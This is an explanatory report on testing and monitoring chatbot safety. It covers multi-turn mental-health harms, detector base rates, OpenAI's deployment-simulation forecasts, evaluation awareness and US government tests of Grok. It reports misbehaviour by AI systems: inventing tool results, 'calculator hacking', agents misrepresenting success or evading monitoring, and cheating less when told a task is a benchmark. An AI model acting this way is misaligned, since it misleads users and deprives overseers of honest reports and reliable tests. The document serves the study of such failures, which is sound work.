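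In the month the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the rules. OpenAI also found that the classifier it uses to screen content had sometimes underestimated the severity of harmful content and let it through. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), in September the company began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it considered more consistent about safety.

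### Why single-message tests miss this harm

A refusal benchmark tests a model on requests it should refuse, and these conversations may not contain any. In one of the San Francisco cases, a father alleges that philosophical discussions with ChatGPT convinced his 15-year-old son that someone of his character was bound to suffer. He told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Questions about flourishing would not be on a list of harmful requests, so a refusal benchmark would not test them.

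Refusal may also be the wrong response, because it can leave a person in distress alone with the problem. To respond well, the model might have to continue the conversation, decline to confirm a false belief and encourage the person to call someone.

As in the airport example, earlier messages affect the reply. If a user has spent 80 messages persuading the model that their family is against them, a test that sends only message 81 gives the model a different input from the one it had in the conversation.

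A person may mention suicide in one chat and start another the next day, so OpenAI uses a safeguard that summarizes warning signs from separate conversations. OpenAI runs the whole-conversation tests described earlier with and without this safeguard. It found that users in ordinary chats showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This suggests the safeguard does little to spoil everyday use, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous conversations the safeguard catches.

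### Tests with simulated users

A fixed script can include many messages, but the user's next line stays the same whatever the model says. In a simulation, a program plays the user and responds to each reply, so if the model encourages a delusion in message 5, the simulated user expresses a stronger one by message 15.

OpenAI used such simulations for its August 2026 models, covering mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. It scores every reply and reports the share that comply with its policies. Even if 99% of replies comply, about 40% of conversations with 50 replies will contain at least one violation, assuming failures are independent. A buyer should therefore also ask for the share of conversations that contain a violation.

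In these tests GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway, because bad responses had not increased when it tried the model on live users. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two results disagreed. Live use is the more realistic test, but it can easily miss a change in how a model handles a topic as rare as self-harm. Suppose each version handles a million messages and 0.05% of them, or 500, concern suicide. If bad replies rose from 2% to 3% of those, the count would go from 10 to 15, a difference that chance could easily produce. How reassuring OpenAI's live result is therefore depends on how many relevant conversations it included.

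OpenAI kept the simulations in its October system cards, including the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. It also added MentalHealthBench, a benchmark for less dramatic conversations that more than 80 licensed experts helped build. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most earlier tests focused on emergencies and left a gap around everyday stress and difficult relationships.

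The research organisation Transluce published the largest independent test in August 2026. It simulated 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania in more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants. Automated judges looked for 14 kinds of behaviour that Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they would still help with creative writing when the details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide.

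Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. Transluce could test the older models only through the API, without the chatbot apps' safeguards. For newer models, special access let it compare the API with the apps, and it found that the apps were not generally safer except for their banners with links to help. Transluce depended on three of the developers for that access, but it published a template of its legal agreements with them, along with the transcripts and the judges' results, so others can check its work.

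A model can be safer than its predecessor and still not be safe enough. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all six of its categories of teen safety. A month later, the child-safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI compared two models, while Common Sense Media judged whether the product was acceptable. They may also have tested different models and harms.

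### How often distress appears in real use

None of these tests measures prevalence, or how often something happens in real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates for ChatGPT. The last two columns show how much less often an updated GPT-5 gave undesired responses than the August version. The offline column is calculated from the compliance scores OpenAI reported.

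| Possible sign in the conversation | Users per week | Messages | Fewer undesired responses, real use | Fewer undesired responses, offline test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% | 94% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. The figures cover possible signs rather than diagnoses, and some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The columns for users and messages can't be combined either. For suicide, the user column includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message column also includes implicit signs.

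The offline tests showed a larger improvement than real use did in two of the three rows. A relative fall also doesn't show how many bad responses remain. A 65% cut could take the rate from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI did not publish the rates in real use.

Clinicians who judged the same answers agreed on which were bad 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had labelled them by coin toss. By the clinicians' ratings, the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, which is older than the comparison model in the table.

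### Monitoring a product step by step

Production monitoring means checking how a product behaves in real use after release. An operator can start by recording the configuration behind each conversation, so that it knows which version failed. It then draws a random sample of conversations for people to read. This is the only part of monitoring that gives a fair picture of ordinary use, including failures nobody thought to look for, but it is a poor way to find rare problems. If 0.15% of conversations involve suicidal thoughts, a sample of 1,000 will contain 1.5 such conversations on average and has a 22% chance of containing none.

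To find more of them, the operator runs an automated detector over all conversations and flags suspicious ones. Trained reviewers then read the flagged conversations in full, because the danger may lie in the sequence of messages. Mixing in some unflagged conversations, without telling the reviewers which are which, keeps the flag from influencing their judgement and shows what the detector misses.

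User reports come in separately, through ratings, complaints and calls to staff. They can reveal a kind of harm that the detector was not built to find. For example, the retailer might learn from a phone call that its assistant had told a customer to keep using a faulty heater.

Once reviewers confirm a serious failure, someone needs the authority to act that day, even on a weekend. In the sycophancy case, OpenAI could quickly reduce the problem with a new system prompt, but fully fixing it meant returning to the old model, which took longer. The operator should also save the conversation, contact anyone who may still be in danger, look for similar cases and add the failure to the tests for later versions.

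Finally, the operator compares versions, ideally by assigning users to them at random during the same weeks. If it compares this month with last month, a change in season or customers can look like a change in the model. The detector and the definitions have to stay the same too. Even then, a new version that talks more about feelings may set off more false alarms without being less safe, so reviewers need to check samples of flags from both versions.

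### Why most alerts are false

A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that 0.15% of a million conversations involve suicidal thoughts, and that a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity:

- of the 1,500 true cases, it flags 1,350 and misses 150;
- of the 998,500 other conversations, it wrongly flags 1%, or 9,985;
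- of its 11,335 alerts, 1,350 are true, which is about 12%.

The detector is rarely wrong about any one conversation, but so many conversations are harmless that its false alarms outnumber the true alerts by more than seven to one. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Making the detector stricter reduces false alarms but misses more people in danger. A detector whose alerts are right 12% of the time may be acceptable if an alert leads only to a helpline number, but not if it leads to a call to the police.

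These figures are for distress, and bad replies to distressed people are rarer. If the product responded badly in 5% of the 1,500 cases, there would be 75 bad replies per million conversations. A detector that was as accurate at finding bad replies as at finding distress would raise about 10,000 false alarms while catching 68 of those 75.

### Correcting the raw rate

An operator that reported every alert as a case would put the prevalence at 1.13%, more than seven times the true figure. If it knows the detector's error rates, it can correct for them with a formula that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

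true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives

(0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001335 / 0.89 = 0.0015

or 0.15%, as it should. But the answer depends heavily on the specificity. If the true specificity were 98.9%, the same raw rate would give a prevalence of 0.04%, and if it were 99.1%, the answer would be 0.26%. At 98.8% the formula gives a negative number, which is a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong. To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, reviewers would need to label about 38,000 harmless conversations. The error rates must also come from the operator's own traffic, because a detector that works well on adults' messages in English may do worse on teenagers' slang.

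It takes less work to have people check a random sample of the alerts. Suppose they read 500 of the 11,335 and confirm 60, or 12%. That implies about 1,360 true alerts, give or take 320. The missed cases are harder to count. If reviewers read 10,000 random unflagged conversations and find no true cases, the earlier formula for clean tests gives an upper bound of 0.03%, or about 300 missed cases among the 988,665 unflagged conversations. These estimates give a usable range if the reviewers' labels are right.

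### What the vendor and the operator can see

Reading conversations intrudes on users' privacy, and people who expect a stranger to read their words may stop asking for help. In August 2025, OpenAI had human reviewers examine cases where its systems detected a user planning to harm others, and it could refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the private nature of the conversations. That policy protects people who would fear a police visit, but it also means that OpenAI could detect an emergency and have no way to send help in person.

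An operator can reduce the intrusion by removing names, limiting who may read the sample and deleting it after a set time. Each of these also makes the monitoring less effective. Without the user's age, a reviewer may not realise that the conversation involved a child, and without last month's logs, nobody can check whether a newly discovered failure had already been happening. Some business customers also forbid the model vendor from storing their conversations, so the vendor has nothing to sample and the monitoring is up to the operator.

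An operator such as a retailer can see whether a refund went through, whether the customer called the next day upset or angry, and whether the same person has written from the same account every night for a week. The vendor lacks this information even if it stores everything, because it sees only the text that passes through its model. But the vendor sees text from many companies, so after an update it may notice a fault that no single company has enough traffic to detect. Their contract should therefore require each to tell the other about serious failures.

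Neither of them sees much of what happens after the conversation ends. A customer who follows bad advice about a heater may never mention the chatbot to anyone.

### Few complaints, and late ones

Few complaints from millions of users are weak evidence that a vendor's product is safe, because someone has to notice the harm, connect it to the product and take the trouble to report it. Users of the sycophantic GPT-4o often liked the answers that were bad for them. A person with a delusion is unlikely to report a chatbot for agreeing with it, and someone who has died cannot report anything. If one in 200 harmed people complains, a record of no complaints is compatible with about 600 people harmed, by the 95% standard used earlier. Nobody knows the real reporting rate for most products, and it probably varies with the type of harm. A sudden rise in complaints is still worth investigating at once.

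Even good monitoring finds a harm only after it has reached someone. A product with a million conversations a day and a serious failure in one out of 100,000 will have ten such failures a day, and perhaps 30 by the time reviewers have found a few, understood them and withdrawn the update. The retailer, with 5,000 conversations a day, would wait 20 days on average for its first failure. Releasing an update to 1% of users at first limits the number of people exposed, but it makes a rare failure take 100 times as long to appear. A developer can look for some of these failures before release by replaying real conversations through the new model.

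## Forecasts from real conversations: OpenAI's deployment simulation

Deployment simulation is OpenAI's name for replaying old conversations through a model it has not yet released, to estimate how often the model will misbehave once people use it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts for three ChatGPT models with what happened after release. Few of the tests described so far produce forecasts that could be proved wrong this way. A vendor's 98% refusal rate, for example, doesn't predict what customers will experience, so their experience can't contradict it.

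### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose that people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to release GPT-5.4. The method has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and discards the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
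4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the judge's instructions for each. The judge, another language model, labels the replies, and the share that it labels as bad is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same judge labels a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies under the same instructions, and the team compares the two rates.

If a user asked GPT-5.2 for a recipe and then complained about the one it gave, GPT-5.4 would receive that conversation and answer the complaint. Only this last reply is new, so the simulation doesn't show how the user would have reacted to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

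As in routine monitoring, the random sample gives a fair picture of ordinary use, so the result is already a rate per reply.

### Whose conversations OpenAI replayed

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with names and other identifying details removed. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out reasoning before they answer.

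The team forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or replies that encourage emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern the model's honesty about its own work, for example whether it invents a tool's output or says it is working in the background when it isn't.

The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, OpenAI staff, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, everything sent through the API, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. These are large exclusions. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive. The retailer's assistant would reach the model through the API, so the sample would have included none of its conversations.

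### Two simpler forecasts to beat

A new method is worth its cost only if it beats what developers already have. Williams and colleagues compared theirs with two alternatives.

OpenAI's system cards already report a test called Challenging Prompts, made of real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. If the new model gives more bad answers to them than the old one, the natural forecast is that it will also misbehave more in use. To turn a test score into a rate, the team fitted a line for each category:

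log(rate in use) = α × log(share of bad answers on the test) + β

Each line had two unknowns and was fitted to only three earlier models, so these forecasts were bound to be shaky. The test can also get the direction of change wrong. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of bad answers on violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the test, while the rate in use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies.

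The other alternative takes no work at all. It assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

### How good the forecasts were

For content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). Challenging Prompts was correct in seven (54%). Three of its six misses were for extremism, where no model gave any bad answers on the test, so it predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation would be correct in nine of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven of ten. A test that can't register a change is still flawed, but the simulation's lead on the remaining cases is small.

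The forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and model. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others with every model, and any sensible forecast will reproduce this. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

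Here are some of the individual forecasts, in bad replies per 100,000:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encourages emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
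| States as fact what its reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method at its best, since invented tool results more than tripled and OpenAI could have known this before release. The last row shows it at its worst, on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about three. Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low.

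To compare whole sets of forecasts, the team used a standard score. If a forecast is p, and K of N real replies turn out to be bad, the loss is

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower loss means that the real count was less surprising under the forecast. In 11 of 20 categories, the simulation had a lower loss than a forecast that assumed no change, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66, so there is no evidence of an advantage). A few common behaviours determined this result. The simulation did much better on invented tool results and much worse on false statements of fact, and these differences almost exactly cancelled out. It also did worse on calculator hacking, which made its average the higher of the two.

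Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it matters most, with a smaller error than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers do most need warning of large changes, which a no-change forecast can never give. But selecting categories with large changes guarantees that the no-change forecast does badly, and before a release nobody knows which categories those will be. In the other nine categories, the simulation had the smaller error in only three.

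The team also revised its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release. It registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved its software and registered a new set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the study looked at the outcomes. Afterwards it corrected two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. With the corrections, the simulation still beat the rates derived from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this result should no longer count as confirmatory. The forecasts for the earlier models were all retrospective.

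*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the research, reports a median error across categories of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. A buyer could reasonably rely on such a forecast to tell a failure that happens once in 500 replies from one that happens once in 50,000, but would need a more precise method to learn whether an update had made a given failure 30% more common.

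### An unrealistic replay, or different users

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate these two causes, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The users' messages were the same, so any gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the replay itself or from chance. To measure the effect of different messages, the team also replayed GPT-5.2's conversations through GPT-5.4 with the same software and compared the two results.

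Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search in April returns different pages from the same search in January.

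This is good news for the method, since engineers can make a replay more faithful but can't control what users will type. But the result comes from one pair of similar chatbots, and a release that changed what people use the product for could make the error from shifting usage much larger. For the typical category, rates also varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing system prompts during those weeks. Replaying only the latest conversations would probably help.

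Agents need the most elaborate replay. A coding agent may call its tools hundreds of times in one task, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 tasks that its own employees had given to Codex. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that day, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only network services. A judge model then compared a real run with a simulated one and had to say which was real. When the simulator had none of these resources, the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them, the judge chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. The judge was GPT-5.4, and a better judge might still notice differences.

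### How rare a failure the replay can find

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, 200,000 replayed messages would contain one case on average and have a 37% chance of containing none.

For kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed, the limit is higher, because an audit may miss a single odd reply. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. For the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations they audited after release, this gives a threshold of about 0.003%, or one in 35,000, because a failure at that rate would appear about 20 times on average and almost certainly at least ten times. The audit found no new kind, which supports the claim that none occurred above that rate, if the assumption holds.

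There is little evidence for the assumption. The only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in the period is calculator hacking, which began with GPT-5.1. The audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release, but the team already knew about the behaviour when it ran the audit, and the behaviour was fairly common.

Anything much rarer needs another method, such as the tail forecasts that Jones and colleagues made from a few hundred requests.

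### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, or its belief about what the test is for. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score won't reflect its behaviour in use. OpenAI notes that this has already affected the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend.

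Replayed conversations contain few clues that they are tests, because they began as real conversations. The team looked for three signs of test awareness in GPT-5.2. Two of them were in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. "Metagaming" here means any reasoning about how somebody might oversee or grade the model. The scheming tests check for covert sabotage and deception.

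| Sign of awareness | Real use | Replay | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the conversation a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Writes that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The gap in the first row is very large, and even a simple model could produce it. The reasoning behind these labels was mostly based on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When the model mislabeled real use as a test, the user was often trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

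GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations here, but in a real forecast the new model has to continue an older model's conversation and might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. The two lower rows also count only what the model writes down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open-weight models in staged scenarios about agent misconduct and found that most of them almost never mentioned being tested. It warns that a monitor that reads only a model's output will miss awareness that the model acts on without stating it.

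### Safer at work than in the test

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, November 2026), a study from OpenAI, reports that all six models made the right choice less often in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. The models were working as agents on long tasks and had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model behaves well only while it thinks somebody is watching.

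This comparison assumes that the situations in the tests were about as hard as those in real use. If they were harder, agents would do worse in them even without knowing that they were tests. So Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment within the tests. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but giving it a purpose for the evaluation had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the stated purpose was true.

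In *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, the consultancy SEIKOURI reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when it learned that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 18% of the time when the stated purpose was resistance to prompt injection. A plausible explanation is that a model watching for planted instructions mistakes a genuine warning for one and ignores it. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use also most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

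A wrong guess can lower other scores in the same way. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the open model Qwen3-32B's responses to a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when its reasoning described a test of its limits.

The bias can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice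 calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a coding task whose flaw was accidental, which would be consistent with it having learned to spot planted traps.

Let a be the share of test runs in which a model believes that somebody is checking its conduct, t its failure rate in those runs and u its failure rate otherwise. Then

measured failure rate = a × t + (1 − a) × u

If Fable 5.2 formed this belief in half of its runs and failed at the two rates above, a test would measure a failure rate of 20.5%, compared with 34% without the belief. The bias is a × (t − u), so a tester has to know how often the model holds the belief and how much the belief changes its behavior. A belief that raises the failure rate, as a wrong guess about the purpose did for GPT-6.1 Sol, biases the result upward.

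Vendors are more likely to report the first of these quantities. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic scores each transcript from its automated audits for evaluation awareness. In 43% of them, the score was high enough to mean that awareness had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A buyer needs that estimate to correct the results.

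OpenAI's six models behaved better as agents in deployment than their test scores suggested, which may be good news for those models. But the scores partly measured how well each model identified the purpose of the test, so a later model could gain many points by getting better at this without becoming any safer in deployment. OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between test scores and behavior in deployment.

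### What a replay leaves out

When a product gains a new tool, users start asking for things that the old product could not do, and a replay of old conversations includes none of those requests. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing its internal use of a new model for long-running tasks after incidents that it had not anticipated in its existing tests. It then built new tests from those incidents, and argued that a useful test has to match real tasks in length as well as kind.

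A replay also uses messages people wrote to the old model, so it can't show how they would behave differently with the new one. If the new model is warmer, people may confide in it more, stay longer and come back the next night, and by the twentieth message the conversation will be unlike any in the sample. The simulated users described in the previous section can show such changes, though their designers have to guess how people would behave. Attackers would also adapt to the new model.

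The clearest gap in deployment simulation is rare catastrophes. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users could produce such a failure many times a year. A developer might accept that risk if the harm is a leaked address, and rely on monitoring to catch it. But if the harm is workable help with a biological weapon, a low forecast from ordinary traffic is almost irrelevant, because the people who want such help are few and determined. OpenAI presents deployment simulation as an addition to red teaming and other targeted tests. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists it beside monitoring of training and internal use, and treats fixed tests and adversarial audits separately.

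### Public conversations for outside testers

Only OpenAI could have run this study, because it alone has the conversations. It also wrote the list of misbehaviour and supplied the judge, GPT-5 Thinking. Checking the forecast after release doesn't remove this dependence on OpenAI. If the judge misses half of the bad replies both in the replay and in real use, the forecast will match the measured rate, but both will be half the true rate. For the categories about honesty, the judge also reads the model's chain of thought, so a model that learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning would appear to misbehave less in both the replay and real use.

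Outsiders can do part of the work with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its makers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. That accuracy is useful for a first look but too low to justify a buyer's choice between two vendors.

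In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked more closely at where the public data fall short. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. When the judge could not see the model's reasoning, as an outsider could not, the average error on the honesty categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, though the effect was much worse for judging whether the model had concealed its uncertainty.

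They also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers. The judge was GPT-5.4, which Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. A judge from a different company would have been a better check. The ranking did agree closely with one that Anthropic researchers had produced from simulated conversations, for the 11 models in both rankings.

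Better public data on agents are starting to appear. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own work. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2%. These rates were observed in models already in use, but a replay could start from the same sessions.

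Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes an agreement to place its staff at OpenAI for six weeks to assess the company's internal alignment tests and publish findings. The assessment could answer questions about the judges that no public dataset can.

The retailer has its own customers' conversations, which neither Transluce nor OpenAI has. Before moving its assistant to a new model, it could replay last month's conversations through the new configuration, using a dummy refund system, and have staff check a sample of the judge's labels. At 5,000 conversations a day, that gives about 150,000 replies. A failure that happens once in 10,000 replies would appear about 15 times, while one that happens once in 100,000 would have a 22% chance of not appearing. The retailer would need a lawful basis for reusing what customers wrote. It would also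 have to test the assistant separately against the hidden instructions in a fraudster's email, unless a fraudster had already sent such an email.

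## A purchasing decision: the US government's tests of Grok

US government agencies have several times had to decide how to act on test results for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. They tested it, agreed on a price for it, left it off one platform and put it on others, and kept nearly all the test results private.

### From the July 2025 posts to America.gov

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on the social network X. According to FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok*, an instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims was apparently added to its system prompt and later removed. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reports that xAI apologised and blamed a change to a code path. On either explanation, the cause seems to have been the text and software around the model rather than the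 model itself. That same month, the Pentagon made awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025).

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, was already studying Grok. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a platform where federal employees can try different AI models, but did not include Grok. GSA said a model's absence did not mean "exclusion or a final determination".

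In September 2025 GSA announced an agreement that lets any federal agency buy Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents until March 2027. GSA's press release doesn't mention safety tests, but an unnamed GSA official described some to FedScoop (*xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*). GSA's AI safety team had examined Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the July failures and looked for their cause. The chief data officer's office then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines.

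On 23 February 2026, Axios reported that the Pentagon and xAI had agreed to use Grok in classified systems. Four days later, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) quoted an internal GSA report that said Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". At the time, the USAi website displayed xAI's logo but offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

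Government use of Grok has grown since then. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added it to GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its three million staff. This version is cleared for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). On 29 September the government launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers the public's questions from about 29,000 official websites. The administration's chief design officer told CNBC that the chatbot uses Grok and Google's Gemini (Blanco, 2026, *America.gov*).

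### What rests on unnamed sources

The purchasing agreement and the GenAI.mil launch are on the record, and anyone could see that USAi didn't offer Grok. The reasons behind the decisions are harder to establish. People whom the Journal did not name said that:

- safety concerns were the main reason for Grok's absence from USAi;
- a classified review by the National Security Agency in November 2024 found security concerns with Grok that other models did not raise;
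- the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, Matthew Johnson, resigned partly because safety had become an afterthought there;
- recent tests found Grok more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which bad data corrupt what a model learns or relies on.

These claims are more credible because they concern three separate agencies and are consistent. But people who talk to reporters about an internal dispute are often on the losing side, and the 2024 review came before xAI released Grok 3 or Grok 4. Johnson neither confirmed nor denied the account of his resignation, and referred the Journal to a post in which he praised his team for delivering in "impossible situations". Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated several of the claims in a March 2026 letter to the defense secretary, but she cites the Journal for them, so the letter doesn't confirm them independently (Warren, 2026).

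The officials who spoke on the record defended the decisions. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said the agency had put Grok through a thorough internal review and would keep it "on schedule", which probably refers to GSA's catalogue of approved products. A Pentagon spokesman called xAI a "national champion" and said the department looked forward to using Grok on GenAI.mil. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Journal.

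Warren asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its usual test and evaluation process, and what would stop Grok from leaking military information. J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen notes in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (2026) that the Energy Department was already trying out Grok at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, while the department's inventory listed Grok's pre-deployment testing as "in-progress". This suggests that use began before the tests were complete, though it doesn't show that the pilot did any harm.

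### No prompt, a normal prompt and a hostile one

Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, explained the agency's method in August 2025. Testers first run a model without a system prompt to see how it behaves "in a neutral fashion". They then add an ordinary system prompt, and finally a "negative" one that pushes the model towards bad behaviour. Each condition tells a buyer something different, as these made-up results for two models show:

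| Harmful requests fulfilled | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 20% | 2% |
| Normal system prompt | 1% | 1% |
| Hostile system prompt | 60% | 5% |

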